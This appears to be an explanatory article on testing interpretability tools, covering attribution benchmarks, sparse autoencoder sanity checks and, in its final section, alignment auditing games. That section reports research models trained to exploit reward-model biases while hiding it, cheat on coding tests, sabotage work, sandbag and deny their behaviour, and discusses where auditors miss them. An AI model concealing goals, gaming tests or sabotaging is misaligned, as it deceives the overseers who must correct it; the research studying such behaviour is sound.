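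The benchmark's most useful find was a bug in Captum. In the network with irrelevant inputs, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these inputs should get an attribution of 0. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the class scores and then subtracting the average contribution across classes, which removes anything that all classes share. Captum subtracted the average when a user asked about the probabilities, but not about the class scores. When Lee and colleagues subtracted it for the class scores too, DeepLIFT's error fell from 62.9 to 0.

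The faulty version of DeepLIFT had an error of only 0.002 on an ordinary network trained on the same task, lower than four of the other six methods, so a test on trained networks alone would probably have missed the bug.

The benchmark itself has a flaw in the network with meaningful zeros, which is meant to test whether a method gives credit to an input whose value of 0 matters, such as a heart rate of 0. The benchmark computes the correct score by replacing the input with 0 and measuring the change. Replacing an input that is already 0 changes nothing, so its "correct" score is 0. InputXGradient also gives such inputs a score of 0, so its large error must come from the other inputs.

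### Metamorphic testing of SHAP and LIME

Handcrafted networks provide a test oracle, but a bank can't replace its model with a handcrafted network. Metamorphic testing works without an oracle. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs for related inputs should compare with each other. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but knows it must equal the sine of π − 1.3. If the program gives two different answers, at least one is wrong.

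*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this idea to explanations. If SHAP scores income above age, anyone who can run the model can check whether shifting income changes the prediction more than shifting age by the same amount, as it should.

They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices and one of wine ratings, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. (A "Rashomon set" is a group of models that are about equally accurate but may work differently.) They then tested five relations on 50 inputs per dataset. The table shows how often SHAP and LIME broke each one:

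| Relation | Houses, SHAP / LIME | Wine, SHAP / LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-scored input changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% / 6% | 26% / 20% |
| If two models share a top input, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% / 2% | 14% / 14% |
| If two models have different top inputs, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% / 72% | 66% / too few cases |
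| Shifting inputs with scores near 0 changes neither prediction nor explanation much | 33% / 30% | 28% / 26% |
| The two top inputs change the prediction in proportion to their scores | 51% / 33% | 70% / 69% |

Random scores, tested for comparison, broke the fourth relation every time. A random ranking of the inputs has a correlation of about 0 with the model's actual sensitivity to them. SHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.63 for houses and 0.29 for wine, and LIME's had 0.71 for houses and 0.31 for wine. Both tools' rankings therefore partly reflect the models' actual sensitivity, but they are much less reliable for wine, where the 11 chemical measurements are correlated.

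The third relation concerns disagreements between models. When SHAP named different top inputs for two models, the models' behaviour usually didn't confirm the difference, and Spieker and colleagues suspect that many such differences come from the explainer. LIME named the same top input for all 27 wine models, so it never violated the relation there, but neither would a broken tool that always named the first column. That input may really dominate, or LIME may be missing differences between the models.

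Spieker and colleagues warn that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer failed. For example, the correct scores for the linear model with three inputs are 6, 2 and −4, so the first input should have 1.5 times the effect of the third. But shifting each of these two inputs by 1 changes the output by 3 and 1 respectively, a ratio of 3. The correct scores break the fifth relation because a score depends on the input's distance from the baseline as well as its weight. Some of the violations in the last row (33% to 70%) may have the same cause. Running the relations on handcrafted networks first would show how often correct scores break them.

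### What small models can show about large ones

One objection to these tests is that nobody deploys a network with ten inputs and weights set by hand. Lee and colleagues accept that a method may perform differently on real models, and their own experiment with a language model supports the objection.

One test uses a small Llama model trained to answer any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character, so an attribution tool should give that word most of the credit. There were two versions of the model, one trained more aggressively than the other, and both gave this response every time. The milder version solved 50.8% of a set of school maths problems, about as many as the original model, while the more aggressively trained one solved only 8.0%. On the aggressively trained version, a method that deletes one word at a time achieved a perfect score of 1.000, and Shapley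 value sampling scored 0.669. On the milder version, their scores fell to 0.078 and 0.057. The methods may have become less accurate, or the milder model may have been responding to other words as well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the model's weights were learned in training, not set by hand.

A pass on a simple model is therefore weak evidence about a more realistic one. Sanchez and Yu (2026) take a similar view in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. To reach the fourth of the five tiers in their grading scheme, an interpretability method must recover known answers and also be tested on at least dozens of varied tasks. They graded four methods that Yu had helped develop, and none fully met that tier.

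A failure on a simple model is much stronger evidence than a pass, as long as the expected answer isn't just a convention. Captum runs the same DeepLIFT code on large networks as on small ones, so a small network was enough to expose the bug. The conflict network disproves the general claim that an input with a gradient-based score of 0 had no effect.

It doesn't show how often this happens in practice. On trained networks, the error of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on the conflict task fell from 0.175 to about 0.06, possibly because training spreads the conflict over many neurons. But a user can look for the same failure in a large model without knowing how the model works. In the medical example, deleting the drug from the patient's record would lower the predicted risk by 5 points, which would show that the drug's score of 0 was misleading.

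## Sparse autoencoders that find features in untrained networks

Attribution tools score inputs that the user already knows about, such as income or a pixel. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a list of features from a model's activations, and nobody has a correct list to compare it with. Researchers have therefore tested SAEs with the weight-randomization check that Guided Backpropagation failed, and in many cases the SAEs' scores barely changed when the model's weights were randomized.

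### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B). A single number rarely means anything by itself. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of all the numbers. It can then represent many more concepts than there are numbers, as long as the directions overlap only slightly and few concepts are active at once.

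An SAE is meant to recover these directions. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is. Its decoder holds the dictionary, which assigns one direction to each feature. Multiplying each active feature's direction by its activity and adding the results should give back the original activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the two steps as follows, with a for the original activations, f for the feature activities and â for the reconstruction:

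f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ turns most features off, for example by replacing negative values with 0. In the standard version, training minimises this loss:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. The TopK version has no penalty and keeps only the k most active features.

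Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activations perfectly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 with two active features and 0.5 with one, so training favours the single feature. But the model may have separate concepts for "French" and "law" along the first two directions. If they often occur together, the SAE can learn a "French law" feature that the model doesn't have.

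Researchers usually report the quality of the reconstruction as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average activations scores 0.

### How features get names and scores

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand. An automatic pipeline collects the texts on which a feature is most active and gives them to a language model, which writes a short explanation, such as "phrases about economic development". A language model then uses only this explanation to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automatic interpretation score.

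The prediction can take several forms. In simulation, the language model estimates the feature's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activity. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the pipeline marks tokens in each text, correctly in some texts and wrongly in others, and the language model identifies the correct markings. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

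### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- Step 0 is the model as it was before any training.
- In the fully randomized version, random numbers replace all the weights. Each matrix keeps the average and spread it had after training.
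- The partly randomized version keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomizes the layers in between.
- The noise control keeps the trained layers, but gives every token a fresh random vector each time it occurs.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to name and score them, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained and random models also tended to be closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control. The random versions of the smallest models had relatively low interpretation scores, so the problem seems to get worse as models get larger.

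The noise control helps explain the result. Its layers are fully trained, but it gives the word "papers" a different vector each time the word appears, so the SAE has no stable direction to find. A random model gives "papers" the same vector every time, and its layers scramble that vector in a fixed way, so the SAE can learn a direction for the output. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a word has a consistent vector, and much less on whether the model has learned anything.

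The published examples fit this account. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "trainers", another on "papers" and a third on "Fest". A feature in the fully randomized model was active on "Stark", in texts about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The pipeline described this feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The feature tracks only the letters "Stark" in a model with random weights, but a reader could mistake the description for a finding about how the model represents power.

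An untrained network does respond consistently to "papers", so the SAE has described its activations correctly. But a high score isn't evidence that training put the feature there.

Random layers may also make activations easier to reconstruct. Heap and colleagues generated structured data and pure noise, and an SAE needed much less activity to reconstruct the structured data than the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a small random network. They do not claim to know how much this effect contributes to the result in language models.

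### How much comes from the scoring

Other interpretability researchers accepted these results but attributed part of the effect to the scoring pipeline. A feature that is active on a single token is the easiest to explain, and the scorer only has to look for that token, so a pipeline that gives easy features high scores will rate a model with random weights well. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which the scores did separate trained networks from random ones.

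The paper's own measurements support the reply, showing differences between the trained and random models that an average score hides. The paper reports the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to stay low. Some features in the trained model had both high entropy and a high interpretation score, meaning that they responded to many different words and still matched their explanation. In the random models, features with higher entropy generally scored worse.

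Fuzzing has another weakness. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

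For fuzzing, this share was between 0.02 and 0.35 in every test. Rewording the explanations reduced it to 0.24 on one model and 0.27 on the other, while the share for detection was 0.82 and 0.93. When the pipeline drew a different random sample of texts, the share for detection was only 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who picks the best-scoring features for closer study may therefore be choosing largely at random.

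This unreliability probably doesn't explain the results on random models. Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 features, which are much steadier than individual scores. They also found similar detection scores for trained and random models. A bias towards easy features is the better explanation.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained models and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs and three baselines:

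- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions are random and never change, so only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move a little. Their cosine similarity to the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, has to stay at 0.8 or more.
- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each feature is random. The SAE learns only how strong the match must be and which direction to add.

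If the usual scores measured how well an SAE has learned a model's features, ordinary SAEs should have beaten these baselines easily. The comparison covered reconstruction, automatic interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing takes the single feature that best separates, say, French texts from others, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing swaps feature activities between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Parisians. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

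The table gives the results for one type of SAE, called BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for automatic interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But each baseline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that score, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. The frozen decoder was close on probing but far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder was close on editing but far behind on probing.

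The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because its directions can move partway toward true features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 directions being able to reach a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out close matches but not partial ones, since a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a perpendicular one. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows only about 0.3, editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing from 0.659 to 0.637. Most of each score remained, so this objection is limited.

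Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each setting had only three training runs, so the other comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. Some of the close results on editing are also uninformative. On layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51, but an edit that changed no facts would score 0.5.

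In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a harsher version of the test, filling both the encoder and the decoder with random numbers and setting the threshold so that the usual number of features was active. This random SAE scored 0.694 on automatic interpretation and 0.744 on probing, while the trained SAE scored 0.790 and 0.858. Rerunning the tests changed these scores by only about 0.01, so the trained SAE had clearly learned something. Still, anyone who saw the 0.744 without the comparison might think it came from a weak but working SAE.

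Chanin also shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each feature kept its activity but got another feature's direction. The interpretation score stayed at 0.790 and the probing score hardly changed, because neither calculation uses the decoder. If the pipeline correctly named a feature "refusal" in the shuffled SAE, a developer who turned that feature up to make the model refuse more often would push the activations in an unrelated direction, and the interpretation score would not reflect this. The causal editing score did change, falling from 0.697 to 0.290.

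So a high score doesn't establish that an SAE has found something the model learned. This doesn't mean that SAEs find nothing, and both research teams revised wording that suggested it. Heap and colleagues originally titled their paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". In an earlier abstract, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised abstract reports the same scores but concludes that the metrics are insufficient.

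### Recovering planted features

Artificial activations allow a more direct test because the researchers choose the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct sparsity. When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. A feature counted as recovered if an SAE feature matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

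They then made some features common and others rare, as in real language. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This is worrying for safety assessments, because a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances may depend on rare features. If the SAE has missed those features, a search of its dictionary would wrongly suggest that the model lacks the behaviour.

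SynthSAEBench is a larger and more realistic test of the same kind. Its activations have 768 numbers each and encode 16,384 true features. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" should be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs have 4,096 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real models also have more features than any SAE can hold.

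They treated each SAE feature as a detector for its closest true feature and calculated its F1 score, which is high only if the detector has few false alarms and few misses. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. It trains nested dictionaries, so a small group of general features must work without the rest. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

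Reconstruction was a poor guide to which SAE was best. Matryoshka reconstructed the activations badly. Matching Pursuit, which chooses features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by packing them into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit exploited the overlap to explain more variance, while its recovery of the true features got worse.

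The two teams don't yet agree on which design is best, even though the true features are known. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last of four at both levels of sparsity. They used a different measure of recovery and different training settings, either of which might explain the reversal.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Every true feature in it is a linear direction, the case SAEs were designed for, so a design that fails the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing doesn't guarantee success on a real model whose concepts have a more complicated shape.

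### An audit of SAEBench

Developers of new SAEs mostly compare them on SAEBench, a suite of tests for real language models. Chanin audited six of its scores, including automatic interpretation, a causal-editing test called RAVEL, and two versions of sparse probing. The original uses 5 datasets, while the newer one, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes its classifiers more carefully.

The other two scores measure the effect of switching features off. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the benchmark trains a classifier on biased data, such as a set where all the doctors are men. It then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks that the classifiers for other professions still work. Both scores depend on how many features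 the benchmark switches off.

Chanin first ran the whole suite five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the random seed, which determines a program's random choices. Any variation in the results was therefore noise. If s is the standard deviation of a score across those runs, the difference between two SAEs tested once each has a standard deviation of √2 · s. Because s is estimated from only five runs, a difference has to exceed 2.78 · √2 · s, or about 3.93 · s, to be significant at the usual 95% level.

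| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features off | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features off | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features off | 0.345 | 0.039 |

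On TPP with 50 features turned off, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before a single comparison was evidence of a real difference. The automatic interpretation score looks steady here because it is averaged over 1,000 features, so individual scores can still be unstable, as van der Ben and colleagues found.

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a score put the SAEs in the right order. The correlation for sparse probing was high, at 0.82 on one set of tasks. For TPP, it was −0.03 with 10 features turned off. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 features off but −0.64 with 500 off, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the second setting. Even with 10 off, a perfect dictionary built from the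 true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

This test could not include automatic interpretation or RAVEL because both need real language. Automatic interpretation is therefore among the least tested scores, even though it most directly concerns whether people can understand the features.

The last part of the audit tracked SCR and TPP as SAEs trained, on the assumption that scores on a good metric should generally rise. With 500 features turned off, both scores fell, which would suggest that training made the SAEs worse. With 10 features turned off, the standard setting for SCR, the SCR score also fell for two of four SAEs. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

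sae-probes was the most reliable score overall, but it too had trouble separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, with three training runs for each. Only 7 of 34 measurements distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and one of RAVEL. On several of the remaining measurements, each of the three runs produced a different winner. Progress on SAEs depends on many small improvements of this size, and a developer who tests each variant once may be choosing the luckiest seed.

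Chanin helped write both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. Criticism of SAEBench is more credible from one of its authors, but Chanin also helped design the audit's standard of truth. Changing the details of the artificial data moved SCR's correlation from 0.90 to −0.10, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The results for shuffled and random SAEs and the decline during training were measured on a real model, so they don't depend on artificial data.

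The audit also ran into the change in what layers return in the transformers library, which had caused silent bugs elsewhere. SAEBench's RAVEL code still expected a tuple, so it stopped with an error message, and Chanin fixed the code before collecting any results.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

If an SAE recovers a model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same model should find mostly the same ones. Chanin cites a study in which two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that developers should report this agreement as routinely as they report reconstruction.

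The usual way to compare two dictionaries is to find, for each direction in one, the most similar direction in the other, and average the similarities. This average should also be compared with a baseline, because large dictionaries contain good matches by chance. In 128 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.09 of zero, but the best match for a direction among a couple of thousand random ones is around 0.3.

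Liu calculated this baseline in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* for a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when their dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. On Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline with long enough training.

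*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same pattern when computing power is limited. Reconstruction can appear finished while the similarity between dictionaries is within 1.5% of the random baseline. Someone who stopped training when the loss flattened would have an SAE that reconstructs activations well but whose features depend mostly on the seed. Longer training helped, although agreement about when the features were active improved more slowly than agreement about their directions.

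High agreement can also come from the training procedure rather than from anything in the model, as an early peak in Liu's experiment did. Some training methods restart features that have stopped being active. In the experiment, restarts raised agreement to 0.888 after 10 passes, but it soon fell below the level of SAEs trained without them.

There is also evidence that features that recur across training runs are more useful. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained SAE. Stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare words or spellings. Groups of them covered the same few dimensions in every run, so they weren't pure noise,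 but each SAE divided those dimensions up differently. A user can therefore train several SAEs and trust a feature more if it recurs, although a feature that comes from the text, such as "papers" in a random model, might recur too.

### A k-means comparison with the wrong formula

Even explained variance, the simplest of these scores, has caused problems. In an informal weekend experiment, an interpretability researcher compared SAEs with k-means clustering, a much older method that groups data points and represents each one by the centre of its group. This is like a dictionary in which exactly one feature is active at a time. If clustering reconstructed activations as well as an SAE, good reconstruction would be poor evidence that activations are made up of many separate features.

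On Pythia-70M, clustering at first seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched. Another researcher who tried to reproduce the result got 60%. Using the original code for explained variance raised this to 72%, which suggested that the formula was a source of the discrepancy. The original experiment had used a different definition of explained variance from the one used for the SAE scores.

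Definitions of explained variance that look equally reasonable can give very different results. Suppose one activation has a variance of 100 and a squared error of 10, and another has a variance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Dividing the total error by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives about 90%. Doing the same calculation separately for each activation gives 90% and 50%, an average of 70%.

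With the definitions matched, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance. That was about as good as basic SAEs, but better SAEs often exceed 90%. The researcher corrected the post, kept the original figures available, and now considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

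## Language models with planted behaviours as tests of auditing tools

A sparse autoencoder can score well on benchmarks without helping anyone find a dangerous flaw. Researchers test tools more directly with an auditing game, in which they train a language model to have a hidden goal or habit, then give it to auditors who don't know what that goal or habit is. The game is a positive control for the whole audit, including the people or AI agents who use the tools, much as a planted counterexample is for a verifier.

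### A model that exploits its grader

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The target was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to write whatever a flawed reward model would grade highly. This single hidden motive lay behind dozens of habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. The auditors won if they identified the motive.

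*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues planted the behaviour in several steps. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher grades to answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

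*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. Interpretability tools could lead an auditor to the answer, but Anthropic explains that they did so by helping to trace the odd behaviour to the training that caused it. The researchers had even trained the audit's SAE on the synthetic documents, an advantage an outside auditor would rarely have.

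The replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, shows that audit results can depend heavily on how the behaviour is planted. Marks and colleagues had some success with two techniques that need no access to activations. Their model revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. On the replicated model, both rates were close to zero. A standard SAE, not trained on the documents, contained a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but in the original Llama that feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms. Nobody ran a blind game on the replica, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised the feature as a clue.

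Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play repeatedly. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most for success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so both success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

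A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with an NLA found the cause of the Haiku model's behaviour more often than agents without one, sometimes without seeing the training data that had caused it. But the descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the text never mentions.

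### AuditBench

Testing tools on one planted goal can't show which of them work in general. AuditBench has 56 target models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviours across them. One model flatters its users, another favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on transcripts that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. Many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers then trained them not to. One version of this second stage used mainly examples of good concealment, and a tougher version also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Each behaviour therefore has four models, one for each combination of planting method and second-stage training.

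The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target and use one additional tool, then submits ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any guess describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
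| Chat, plus batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of answers whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the same three techniques without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, a program that holds test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results. None of the three best tools reads activations. Steering changes the activations by adding a direction, in this case one that separates honest answers from dishonest ones. It made the agent less successful because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones.

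Two of the five tools that read or alter activations were steering methods. The others were an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had prepared the target:

| Planted with | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Standard | +6.7 points |
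| Transcripts | Standard | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Tougher | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Tougher | −3.8 points |

A developer who tested these tools only on the first kind of model would have concluded that they help, but on the last kind, no tool of any sort beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Individual tools could still make a large difference. The agent discovered one document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features about AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two batch tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so the SAE's result may overstate its usefulness.

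### Good clues that the agent did not use

Some tools produced accurate clues in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. An SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming was a relevant clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

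Sometimes the agent hardly used a tool. It never tried the plain version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. This may explain why the batch version did so much better, since it needs only one request to produce many samples. A stronger agent alone might close some of the gap.

A program's summary can also omit important evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although the individual transcripts contained clear evidence against all of them. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, read some of the most suspicious transcripts and classified all five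 models correctly within two hours. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result does not show that the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

### What seven detections out of ten can show

Another of Anthropic's agents, which looks for worrying behaviour in hundreds of parallel conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This suggests a detection rate of 70%, but with only ten cases the true rate could be quite different.

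Let p be the true detection rate, n the number of planted behaviours and k the number found. If the cases are independent, the probability of finding exactly i of them is:

P(i) = C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the detection rate at which k or more detections would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. For 7 detections in 10 cases, the interval is 35% to 93%, so the agent might miss anywhere from 7% to 65% of such behaviours.

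When an audit finds every planted case, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is simple to calculate:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

Treutlein and colleagues' three detections out of three therefore give a lower limit of 29% on the detection rate. Raising that limit to 95% would take 72 detections out of 72. The auditor flagged neither of the two harmless models, which by the same calculation is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 84%.

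Repeating an audit on the same model does not add new cases. If a tool always found 7 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours and never the other 7, its success rate over 896 runs would be 50%. Treating the runs as independent would give a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, but with only 14 behaviours the correct figure is closer to 13. The real results are similarly uneven. With chat alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. A benchmark with different behaviours could have reversed the ranking of chat alone and Petri's summaries.

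A detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms. AuditBench's agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model found planted flaws in medical prediction models in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported were not confirmed by a check on the prediction model. An auditor who reports everything unusual will have a high detection rate, so an auditing game needs harmless models too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, some of them harmless but trained to look suspicious. The auditors classified one of the five correctly in the first round and two in the second.

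### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

All these calculations concern planted behaviours. They are weak evidence about flaws that arise in ordinary training if planting leaves traces that those flaws do not leave.

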